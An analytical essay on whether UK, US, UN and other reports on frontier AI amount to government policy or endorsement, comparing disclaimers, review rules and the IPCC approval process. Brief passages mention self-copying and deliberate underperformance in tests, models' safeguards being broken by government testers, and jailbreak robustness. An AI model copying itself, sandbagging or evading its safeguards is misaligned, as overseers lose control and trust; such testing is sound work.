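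The summaries also show how a sentence that is not government policy can come to look official. The summary of Teo's session repeats Annex A's sentence about existential threat almost unchanged, just after a statement that current models present no such risk. It omits Annex A's remark that many experts thought the threat highly unlikely, and instead describes the question as an active discussion among researchers. The government had therefore published the same cautious conclusion twice within about a week, each time with a notice that the document was not its policy. A person who found only the second version could cite it as the position of the United Kingdom, with a link to a "policy paper".

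### Test results from government institutes

The papers of 2023 mostly gathered evidence that others had produced. Government institutes in Britain and the United States now test AI models themselves and publish some of the results, so "not policy" should be read differently when it applies to those results.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. It has tested more than thirty models since November 2023 and at first shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public account of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The institute cautioned that the report was not meant to compare particular models or developers, that it was not a forecast, and that tests miss some of what determines a capability's effect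 in the real world. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, added that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations" and did not assess the risks from AI in the world today.

The government does not disown the findings in any of these cautions. In the same press release, it announced that "the UK has set out a clear, evidence-based view" of what the most advanced systems can do. In its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), it promises an "authoritative picture" and says officials will use the report to inform policy decisions. The Trends Report is not policy because it proposes nothing, whereas the 2023 discussion paper was not policy because the government did not adopt it. Since the government presents the Trends Report's results as true, it is fair to cite the British government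 for the finding that, in AISI's tests, the best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from less than 5 per cent in late 2023 to more than 40 per cent by mid-2025.

The institute's executive summary states that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or underperforming on purpose in tests. The press release made the much broader claim that no models in the tests showed "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". Although the press release is the more ministerial document, it reports the finding less accurately, so the institute's own wording is the better one for developers to cite.

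### Whether a test is a certificate

A developer whose model was tested by a government laboratory may mention the test, and readers may take that as a sign of approval. A statement that a test is neither a certificate nor an endorsement would prevent this misreading. AISI's passage on how to read the Trends Report does not include one, and neither do the press release and the factsheet.

The report also isn't designed to certify models. A certificate needs a named product, a standard to measure it against and a body with the power to fail it. AISI published aggregated results rather than a judgment on each model, and set no pass mark. According to the factsheet, AISI's findings help companies make their own decisions about deployment. AISI also reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested. A developer could therefore truthfully say "AISI tested our model" even if AISI had broken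 the model's safeguards, which by its own account it usually did.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the US, does name the models it tests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the Chinese company's model to be probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release. It rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months earlier.

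A favourable result in the centre's safety tests is not an approval. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A seller could cite that finding, but the summary by NIST (2026) adds that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards however robust they are. The finding only compares models on particular tests, so a model that does better than its rivals may still be unsafe for a given use.

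The centre is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. On the web page of that name, NIST describes the testing as based on voluntary agreements with developers, but does not explain whether a result amounts to approval. Individual reports may have their own notices, and anyone who cites a result should look for one. According to the page, the centre also has interests of its own. Besides evaluating American and "adversary" systems, it is supposed to ensure American dominance of international standards and guard against foreign regulation of American technology. These interests are a good reason to read the appendices, where the centre sets out its methods, but not a reason to reject its measurements of a Chinese model.

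The testing carries out government policy even when no single result is policy. *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews*, an article in the trade publication MeriTalk, reports that the administration's action plan gave CAISI the task of evaluating frontier AI, and quotes a NIST notice about what the centre needed "to deliver on this tasking". By then, officials were acting on a recommendation in the plan.

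An evaluation result could come closest to a certificate in federal purchasing. NIST has announced a memorandum of understanding under which CAISI will support evaluations when the government buys AI for USAi. The General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, runs this platform for other agencies. If a poor result can lose a developer a sale, a good one will begin to look like a licence to sell. But it would show only that a model had met one buyer's needs, and the purchasing agency, not the laboratory, would have made the decision.

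## Convened reports: the International AI Safety Report's independence from governments

The International AI Safety Report is a convened report, so its conclusions are supposed to be the experts' own. Yoshua Bengio, who reviewed the 2023 British discussion paper, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest full edition. About thirty governments have supported the work. The British government, one of them, commissioned the report, owns the copyright and provides most of the staff in the report's office, but says that no government influenced the content.

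A report is independent of a government, as the term is used here, if the government cannot decide what goes into it or remove passages. The government can still influence the report by setting its topic and deadline, or through an official who comments on a draft and persuades the writers, as any reviewer might. Independence from governments is also separate from independence from companies, as Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* points out about a different body. Neither kind makes a report correct, but each removes a reason to distrust it.

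### The mandate and the editions

On 2 November 2023, the British chair of the Bletchley summit announced that the countries represented had agreed to support the development of a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The announcement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), lists 29 countries and the European Union. As host, Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the report and promised to set up a secretariat. A panel of the countries' representatives would advise him.

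The announcement also specified that Bengio's team would summarise existing research, publish before the next summit, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. These terms limited the report's subject and excluded any recommendations the experts might well have had, but they did not dictate its findings. Governments with very different AI policies could hardly have supported a report that told them which policy to adopt.

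The countries agreed to support the writing of a report before it had any findings for them to agree with. In another statement from the summit, the UK government recorded only that all the countries present "welcomed the UK's initiative". Later descriptions are stronger. *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, a UK government press release of January 2025, called the report "mandated by more than 30 countries". "Mandated" is fair if it means that governments asked for the work, but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that they approved the result or that the report has legal force.

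Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul, and the first full report on 29 January 2025, shortly before one in Paris. Two shorter "key updates" followed in October and November 2025. The second full report came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India.

The summits set the timetable for the main editions, and the timetable affected the content without any official needing to edit the draft. In a note at the end of the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the short time available had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". He wanted the next edition to discuss the environment and the global divide in access to AI in more detail. The key updates were less tied to the summits, because Bengio's team wrote them to keep up with a field that he thought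 was moving too fast for a yearly report.

### Who decides what the report contains

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of rules published on 1 February 2024, lets the chair, Bengio, appoint the writers and a group of senior advisers, who are established researchers. He makes the final decision on the scope of the report, the membership of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version".

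The full reports describe the arrangement a little differently. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) states that the independent experts who wrote the January 2025 edition "collectively had full discretion over its content". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say nearly the same of the second report. Joint discretion is not quite the same as giving the chair the last word, and the difference matters when a writer disagrees with the chair. It matters less for independence from governments, since on either description the experts decide the content.

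A few of those experts work for public bodies. Nicole Wheeler, a member of the 2026 writing group, works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that the British government set up. Many others work at public universities. This is a weak tie to government, because researchers on public salaries do not normally take instructions from ministers about what to write. According to the interim report's contributor list, Paul Christiano advised before he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Pascale Fung before she joined Meta.

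Governments take part more directly through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates a member, as do the European Union, the United Nations and, since the first full report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The rules require the panel to comment on drafts and to meet at least twice while each report is being developed. About half of the 33 members in January 2025 worked for a ministry, a public agency or an international organisation. The United States had nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and the United Arab Emirates had nominated an official from the Prime Minister's Office. Britain had nominated Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at DSIT, the department that published the report.

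Bengio thanked the panel members for "initially shaping the report's scope" and then for commenting on the full draft, so their role in the interim report went beyond correcting errors. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the GOV.UK page for that edition, describes the work as "overseen" by the panel. The rules do not support this word, because they make the panel advisory and assign oversight of the report to the chair.

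Recent editions describe a narrower role for the panel. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first key update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) stated that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither it nor the report endorsed any particular policy or regulatory approach. The same words appear in the 2026 report. It is unclear whether the panel's role shrank or only its description changed.

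Under either description, panel members can argue for a change but cannot impose one. When the UK government announced the rules, it said they were inspired by bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). However, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and they have no such power over Bengio's report.

The rules apply expressly to the first two publications, and the chair's team was supposed to review and update the rules before any more were published. They are on a GOV.UK page, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), whose log shows only one update since February 2024, to the list of panel members. The best evidence of who made the decisions for the 2026 report is therefore Bengio and colleagues' account of their own process. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies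 and civil society then reviewed a consolidated draft, and the writers took up feedback "where appropriate". The chair kept ultimate responsibility.

### How the chair handled disagreement

When panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat first seek a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. The members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can have their dissent noted in a footnote or an appendix.

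One member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a public research funder, took up this offer in the interim report. He objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He thought the wording could make readers think humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this might weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for later editions to cover regulatory approaches and assessments of the effect of AI systems on human rights, and called the lack of such assessments a significant omission.

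This appendix is some of the best evidence that governments did not control the text, because it records a government's nominee who objected to the tone and failed to change it. If officials had been in charge of the drafting, they would probably have softened the tone until he was satisfied. The appendix also lets readers see an objection, whereas the Gladstone plan does not, although officials had attacked that plan in workshops. But Seoighe complained about tone, and the small country that nominated him was not paying for the office, so his case does not show what would have happened if the British nominee had objected strongly to a finding. The country in brackets after his name shows who nominated him and does not make his complaint Irish government policy.

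The contents pages of the two full reports list no section for dissent. The panel members may have had no objections left, settled for a footnote, or decided not to press the point. In January 2025 the contributors wrote that they continued to disagree "on several questions, minor and major", but they were referring to the science and did not record who held which view.

### The British government's remaining ties

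Britain is much closer to the report than any other government, because it commissioned the report and chose Bengio as chair. In February 2026, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from Bengio's own Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, still described the second report as commissioned by the UK government. A government can do much to get the report it wants by choosing who writes it, and Bengio's worries about advanced AI were well known by the time of the summit. However, he appointed people who disagreed with him, including Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor as a writer. Narayanan and Kapoor have written a book together that is sceptical of many claims about AI.

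The secretariat is the report's most important day-to-day tie to government. It is mainly a British government office inside AISI, with a smaller group at Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. The January 2025 report lists eight secretariat members from AISI and two from Mila. A year later, there were nine from AISI and five from Mila.

Under the rules, the secretariat handles the administration of recruiting writers, convenes the panel, collates its comments and "coordinates" the edits that follow. It also advises the chair on which writers to choose and how to make the report suitable for policymakers. None of this gives officials authority over the text. But anyone who condenses thirty sets of comments for the chair has to decide which to put first, and the published report does not show those decisions. There is no sign that AISI's staff misused this position.

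AISI described the interim report as "coordinated by AISI" in its *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and outsiders have also noticed Britain's prominence. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank that later reviewed the first full report, called it "the UK-led report" and considered who might take it over: the network of national AI safety institutes, a logical successor with an uncertain future; the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which had experience but a restricted membership; and the International Science Council, which had less political baggage but weaker funding. In January 2025 the British government promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a suitable long-term home. The secretariat was still at AISI when the second report came out.

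The sources are vaguer about money. British officials and Bengio both refer to "operational support", but the contributor and copyright pages give no budget and do not record who paid the writers, so readers cannot tell from them how much of the project depends on British funds. The rules call for openness about contributors' interests, and a short funding statement would have answered this question.

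The copyright and the department's series numbers matter less to the report's independence than they appear to. The interim report is marked "Crown copyright" and the later editions "Crown owned". The second label suits the work of outsiders better, because Crown copyright ordinarily covers what officials write in the course of their duties. The Crown publishes all the editions under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt them, so Britain cannot use its ownership to suppress the text. The editions of 2024 and 2025 also carry numbers in DSIT's research series, from DSIT 2024/009 for the interim report to DSIT 2025/042 for the November update, which identify the publisher. Clifford's AI plan was also Crown copyright, and the government still had to endorse it separately.

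All three main reports have forewords by a British minister and a minister from the country hosting the next summit: Lee Jong-Ho of South Korea in 2024, Clara Chappaz of France in 2025 and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India in 2026. The ministers praised the work and recommended it to policymakers, and some added policy views of their own. Vaishnaw wrote that "responsible openness" of AI models and fair access to computing power and data were essential for India and the Global South. That is an Indian minister's position, not a finding of the report, whose writers make no policy recommendations. The October and November updates have a foreword by Bengio alone.

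Panel members also "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of members updated in July 2025. This makes some reviewers advocates for the report they reviewed, although an official who promotes its findings is not thereby stating national policy. The list still included a US Commerce Department lawyer, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which counts 29 nations in that edition, does not name the United States among the countries that nominated a member.

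### "No industry or government influence"

The British government made its strongest claim about the report's independence on the GOV.UK page for the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. It said a diverse group of academics had written the report, with "no industry or government influence over the content".

This is wrong if read literally. The next sentences on the page describe a review with "valuable input" from industry leaders and civil society, which the chair and the writers included where needed. Bengio thanked these reviewers for making the report more comprehensive. In the introduction, he and his colleagues wrote that the extensive feedback they received after the interim report, from scientists, companies, civil society organisations and policymakers, had "strongly informed" the new text. Most policymakers work in government, and AISI had also commented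 on the interim report.

Bengio left companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but he noted that they were doing much of the relevant research and asked them for evidence for the next edition. Fourteen companies then reviewed the January 2025 report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and OpenAI joined the reviewers for the 2026 report. A developer that cites the report may therefore have commented on a draft of it. The panel included a company executive from the start, because Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony.

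The claim holds up much better if "influence" means control. The published rules give the decision to the chair, the reports describe the writers as having full discretion, and Seoighe's note shows the rules working against a government's nominee. Bengio wrote in 2024 and 2025 that it was important to him that the British government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. He was in a position to know, but he has an interest in the report's reputation and was thanking the same government in the sentence before, so his word is good but not independent evidence.

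The text of the January 2025 report offers a little more evidence of independence. It warns that governments, like companies, often face competitive pressure that may lead them to give risk management a lower priority. It also criticises companies for sharing only limited information about their systems. Sponsors and reviewers with a veto might have wanted both remarks removed, though the remarks are too general to embarrass any particular government or company.

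Drafts showing what the writers changed after officials commented would be stronger evidence of whether governments influenced the content. The rules call for an open process "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues", and governments could use that exception to keep some exchanges private. Without the drafts, it is fair to conclude that no government had the right to decide the content, and that nobody has produced evidence that one did so informally. Other governments describe the report in similar but more careful terms. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026, states that independent experts wrote the report and names the Australian panel member, who works at the national science agency.

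### Two labels on GOV.UK

GOV.UK filed the interim report as "research and analysis" and the full report of January 2025 as an "independent report". Both had the same commission, chair and rules, so the new label is not evidence that the report had become more independent. "Independent report" is the more informative label because editors reserve it for work by people outside government.

The summit chair's announcement of November 2023 is labelled a "policy paper". Unlike the same label on the roundtable summaries, this one is accurate, because the announcement records what Britain had undertaken to do and what the other countries had agreed to support.

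GOV.UK now marks the January 2025 report as withdrawn because, according to the notice on its page, the report has moved to its own website, where updates and future editions will appear. The withdrawal is not a retraction. Later editions have no GOV.UK label, so their readers must rely on the disclaimer.

### The disclaimer, edition by edition

Every edition has a disclaimer on its copyright page. The wording about governments changed once, in November 2025.

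| Edition | Date | The report and governments' views | Ministers who wrote a foreword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | "does not represent" them | UK, South Korea |
| First full report | January 2025 | "does not represent" them | UK, France |
| First key update | October 2025 | "does not represent" them | None |
| Second key update | November 2025 | "does not necessarily represent" them | None |
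| Second full report | February 2026 | "does not necessarily represent" them | UK, India |

Under the earlier disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the chair, any particular writer or adviser, or the governments that supported the work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, changed this to "does not necessarily represent", and the 2026 report repeats the new wording. The change came a few weeks after the October update and about three months before the second full report. The new notice comes with no explanation, and no source connects it with the absence of the United States from the 2026 panel.

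The old disclaimer was too strong as a description of people's opinions. It flatly denied that the January 2025 report represented the chair's views, but a note at the front by the chair, Bengio, plainly gives one of them. The note concerns o3, an OpenAI model whose first results the company released after the writing ended on 5 December 2024. Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". The new wording avoids the contradiction. Bengio may agree with all or most of the report, and a minister who agrees with a finding can say so without appearing to contradict the notice.

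"Represent" can also mean "speak for". In that sense, the old notice meant that the report spoke for no government, while "not necessarily" in the new one leaves open that it might speak for one on some point. The new notice doesn't identify the government or the point, so readers can't use it to attribute a finding to any government. Under either wording, presenting a finding as the view of Britain or France requires a statement from that government. Anyone quoting the disclaimer should check the edition, since "does not represent" is accurate for the October 2025 update but wrong for the report published four months later.

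## Endorsement: how a government takes on a report written by others

A finding in an independent report becomes a government's own view only if the government acts to adopt it. Diplomats choose carefully how to respond to outside work, because some responses commit the government to the content and others commit it to almost nothing. A developer who writes that thirty governments "back" a report could mean almost any of the responses below, which are listed from weakest to strongest.

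| Act | What the government then commits itself to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noting a report | Nothing, for or against | Many UN resolutions |
| Nominating a member of its panel | Taking part in the work | 29 countries, for the 2026 International AI Safety Report |
| Contributing a foreword | Its minister's own words | Britain and India, for the same report |
| Welcoming a report | Approval of the work, and arguably of its findings | Disputed at the 2018 climate talks |
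| Signing a statement | The wording of the statement, as a political promise | The Paris AI summit, 2025 |
| Approving a text | The text as a fair account of the evidence | Summaries of UN climate reports |
| Writing it into law | Whatever the law takes from the report | California's frontier AI law, 2025 |

A government that notes a report neither backs nor endorses it. Nominations and forewords are backing but not endorsement. Approval and legislation are endorsement, but only of what they cover. Welcoming and signing are harder to classify because their meaning depends on exactly what the government welcomed or signed.

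### Backing a report without adopting its findings

In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, handled two outside reports differently. The government answered Clifford's plan with a formal response that took its recommendations forward. Sixteen days later, Kyle sent the first full International AI Safety Report to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee. In his covering letter, Kyle (2025) called the report a landmark for international collaboration and promised to place a copy in the libraries of both Houses, but he accepted none of its findings on the government's behalf. He attributed to the report even the mild claim that people can enjoy AI's benefits safely only if its risks are properly managed.

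Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, went a little further when the 2026 edition came out. In the press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, he said that the report helped to ensure "a strong scientific evidence-base to take the right decisions today". His praise does not commit Britain to any particular finding, but it gives some official backing to the authors' competence, because he would find it awkward to dismiss the report as unreliable a month later.

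Governments can also make it unclear by accident whether they endorse a report. On its web page about the 2026 report, the Australian government introduces most of the findings with phrases such as "the report finds". It then says, without attribution, that uncertainty about AI's progress up to 2030 "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices. Read literally, this is the government's own view. But it may equally be a loose paraphrase of the report, and one sentence on a summary page is weak evidence of national policy.

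### "Takes note of" and "welcomes"

UN General Assembly decision 55/488, *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (September 2001), states that both phrases "are neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The Assembly was reaffirming a rule already in an annex to its rules of procedure, which suggests that some governments had kept reading "takes note of" as polite agreement. The decision governs the Assembly's own texts, so it does not bind a ministry that "notes" a report in a press statement, though diplomats generally use the word in the same way.

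"Welcomes" has no such definition, and governments have disagreed over its use. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, issued a special report on global warming of 1.5°C. At the climate conference in Katowice two months later, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it. The State Department said it was willing to thank the scientists, but that welcoming the report would denote endorsement. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" rather than the report itself.

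All four objectors were members of the body that had issued the report, and its governments had already agreed the summary sentence by sentence.

### The climate panel: approval, adoption and acceptance

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but its member governments formally endorse them, unlike the governments behind the AI report. The IPCC's procedures define three levels of endorsement (IPCC, 2013).

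*Approval* applies to the summaries for policymakers, the short documents that ministers and journalists read. Delegates discuss these line by line until they agree. *Adoption* applies to the longer part of a synthesis report, which combines the findings of several assessments in 30 to 50 pages. Delegates go through it section by section, about a page at a time. *Acceptance* applies to the full assessment reports, which can exceed a thousand pages each. Delegates do not debate these line by line, but by accepting one they declare that it "presents a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject matter".

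Governments agree on the outline and budget of an IPCC report, nominate possible authors, and comment in writing on the second draft and the draft summary. A working group open to all member governments then approves the summary and accepts the chapters. The full panel must also accept the summary. It may record substantial disagreements but cannot change the text.

The scientists keep some protection, because they attend the session and the summary has to agree with the factual material in their chapters. But after a working group has accepted the chapters, the authors may still have to alter them to match the summary that governments approved, and they must list these changes in writing. The list at least lets anyone check whether politics has corrected the science, as a sceptic might suspect.

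Endorsement by the IPCC's member governments covers the evidence, not what to do about it. The IPCC (2021) says in a factsheet that by endorsing a report, governments acknowledge it as "a definitive assessment" developed under its procedures. The summaries are supposed to be relevant to policy but neutral about it. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, argues that approving the summaries gives member states a sense of ownership of the content. But when the panel approved the 1.5°C summary, the United States put on record that acceptance did not imply American endorsement of the specific findings. The United States relied on this distinction at Katowice, though most readers of an "approved" text would miss it.

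The IPCC is also stricter than GOV.UK about labels. Its procedures prescribe the words on the cover, so a full assessment report must be described as accepted by a working group "but not approved in detail". Workshop proceedings must state that the decision to hold the workshop does not imply endorsement of its conclusions. Because the label depends on the procedure each text went through, an editor has much less room to choose the wrong one.

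### What line-by-line approval costs

Approval is slow. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes IPCC working group sessions that last about five days and usually end with a meeting through the night. Delegates are often still on the opening paragraphs at the end of the second day, because anyone can have an opinion about an introduction. One session for the 2007 assessment ran a day over, and some participants called it one of the worst meetings they had ever attended.

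Approval also changes the text. Hughes reports that the summary on reducing emissions in the most recent assessment grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval. In 2014 delegates argued over whether to group countries by income or as developed and developing, a question that bears on who must cut emissions. A side group met over three days without reaching agreement, and the session removed four figures and all the related paragraphs. In the latest round, Saudi Arabia's delegates intervened seven times to insert "unabated" into sentences about cutting emissions, which would limit those sentences to fuel burned without capturing the carbon. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the finding that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept the phrase.

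Most governments say little in these sessions. Hughes estimates that about thirty of the roughly one hundred governments present take an active part, and that the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions in the latest assessment. More than half of the countries that have attended at least one session on a synthesis report were represented by a single delegate, who could not attend side meetings held at the same time. A sentence described as approved by every government has therefore usually been debated by a few dozen of them, while the rest did not object.

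The damage to the science is easy to exaggerate. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, 2016) followed one summary through its revisions and found that most changes came before the plenary session opened, when the authors were mainly working on clarity and rigour. They also found the summaries as readable as other professionally edited ones. One of the team, Christopher Field, had co-chaired an IPCC working group, so he knew the process well and had some reason to defend it.

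Bengio's team does not hold these sessions, which partly explains how it published two updates within about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. But this also means that no government has adopted any of the text as its own. Outsiders also see less of what officials asked for than they do at the IPCC, where governments have a veto. Once a report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies, although Hughes notes that the country names are usually missing from the governments' comments. Readers of the AI report have had nothing comparable.

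### The United States and the 2026 AI report

The United States was among the countries that backed the first full AI report in January 2025. Kyle told Parliament that the report fulfilled the mandate set by the thirty nations at Bletchley, and a US Commerce Department official sat on its advisory panel. A year later Bengio and colleagues counted 29 backing nations, with the United States no longer among them.

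When the second report came out on 3 February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to sign it, though he said the country had given feedback on earlier versions. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and the administration appears to have given no public reason for declining.

American officials may have disliked what the report said about risk, or the administration may simply have been withdrawing from international commitments, as it had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The second explanation fits the wider pattern better. At the Paris AI summit a year earlier, Vice President JD Vance had said he was "not here to talk about AI safety", as RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts. But a government with no interest in the report would be unlikely to have commented on drafts. The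 comments may have come from specialists and the refusal from their superiors, but nobody has said so publicly.

It is also unclear what there was to sign, since the report has no signature page and the published rules do not mention a signature. The report's notice also states that it does not represent governments' views. "Sign" most likely meant agreeing that the country and its nominee should appear in the list of those taking part, because the list is the only public sign of a government's support. Bengio's office may instead have asked each government privately to confirm its support for the final text. Either way, the 29 countries that stayed did not commit themselves to the findings, so the American refusal is not a rejection of them.

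A government that signs a summit statement ordinarily adopts the text as its own, as the signatories did at the Paris summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign, which meant that they would not make the statement's promises. Britain complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, according to RUSI. It had published the first full AI report less than two weeks before, and it objected to the promises, not the evidence. The statement would not have been legally binding even on governments that signed it, although the headline of Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* called it an "international treaty".

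The American refusal to support the 2026 report had no identifiable effect on its content. Bengio had the final decision on the text either way, and American companies still reviewed the draft. The refusal did change which countries can accurately be called backers. The chair's office said that over thirty countries and international bodies had nominated panel members. That total consists of 29 countries plus the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It is therefore wrong to say that more than 30 countries backed the report, or to count the United States, which was on the 2025 list but not the 2026 one.

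Bengio said that the greater the consensus around the world, the better. The United States is only one of about thirty countries, but its absence matters more because most of the leading developers are American. Still, the episode shows an advantage of his rules. If the report had needed approval by consensus, as an IPCC summary does, the United States could have spent a week bargaining over the wording. Instead, it could only decline to be listed, and it gave up its nominee's chance to influence the next edition.

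### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a second body of experts on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with a different balance between scientists and states. Under resolution 79/325, the panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity, and it is to write one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Member states control who sits on the panel, because the Assembly appoints the members on the Secretary-General's recommendation, but they do not control the text. The panel is to present its report to a meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the resolution contains nothing like the IPCC's approval sessions.

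The panel released its first report, which it called preliminary, on 1 July 2026, days before the first dialogue in Geneva. According to *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua, Secretary-General António Guterres called the report "independent science, drawn from every region, and available to every government". Guterres speaks for the UN's secretariat, so his praise commits no member state, and governments' relationship to the report goes no further than having access to it.

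*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that the dialogue convened all 193 member states. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations, saying that these would politicise its work. The mandate left them little choice, but their reason is a good one, because governments that cannot edit a report are more likely to tolerate it if it does not recommend policy.

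States can still influence the panel indirectly. Tanner and colleagues note that its remit lasts three years, after which the Assembly will have to decide whether to continue it and with whom. Members who hope for another term might write with that in mind. Academics have already questioned the panel's independence, and no safeguard in its mandate removes this pressure.

Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw the UN report and the International AI Safety Report converging on the same issues, including biological risks and disruption to jobs. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be, because Bengio chaired one and co-chaired the other, and both reviewed much the same research. If the General Assembly were to "take note of" the panel's report, that would not express approval, under its own decision of 2001.

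### Experts' texts that gained legal effect

Work on frontier AI by experts outside government has recently gained a place in law in both Europe and California, by quite different routes.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office was to arrange for a code of practice showing how they could comply. Independent experts, including Bengio, chaired the drafting groups, and nearly a thousand companies, academics and civil society organisations took part. The drafts had no legal force. The experts delivered the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, assessed it as adequate.

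That assessment gave the Code its standing. Under the Act, a company that signs an adequate code can rely on it to demonstrate that it is meeting its obligations, while a company that does not sign must demonstrate this another way. The Commission and the Board therefore endorsed the Code's measures as a suitable means of complying with the law, but they did not endorse every judgement about risk behind those measures or certify any signatory. The Act also lets the Commission give a code general validity across the Union through a formal legal act, which an assessment of adequacy does not do.

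The Code is an easier case than the Bengio report because its drafters were writing for a regulator from the start. The AI Office organised the process. The drafters were independent in the sense that officials did not write the text, but the Act had already defined their subject.

In California the experts wrote a report, and the binding rules came separately, in a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in September 2024 and turned to a group of academics, which became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. They published their final report in June 2025 and said that it did not argue for or against any particular legislation. Three months later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53. GMF's *Can the Transatlantic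 Community Align on AI Safety?* summarises the law as requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

In the law's opening findings, the legislature credited the working group with recommending sound principles for AI policy. The legislature was entitled to endorse the report, but it endorsed only the principles, in general terms, and not the report's evidence or individual proposals. Findings of this kind explain why legislators acted, and a court might consult them to interpret an unclear provision, but they impose no duties. The duties are in the sections that follow, which the legislature worded itself.

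If the European experts revised the Code, the Commission and the Board would presumably have to assess it again before companies could rely on the new version, whereas developers' obligations would not change if the California academics revised their report.

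## Disclaimers: what they remove and what they leave

A government that endorses a report adopts some of its content. A disclaimer stops readers from assuming that a government agrees with a report because it published, funded or supported it. The disclaimer does not change the quality of the report's evidence.

### What each wording rules out

The notices on the three main reports look alike, but they rule out different things.

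| Report | Wording | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Who is responsible for the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone plan, 2024 | The authors' views "do not reflect the views of" the State Department or the US government | Presenting the plan as the US government's view | That officials reached some of the same views on their own | The authors |
| UK discussion paper, 2023 | "does not represent a policy position of HMG" | Presenting the paper as policy | That the government believes the paper's account of the evidence | Nobody named |
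| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | "does not necessarily represent the views of" the chair, the contributors or the supporting governments | Assuming that any of them agrees | That any or all of them do agree | The chair |

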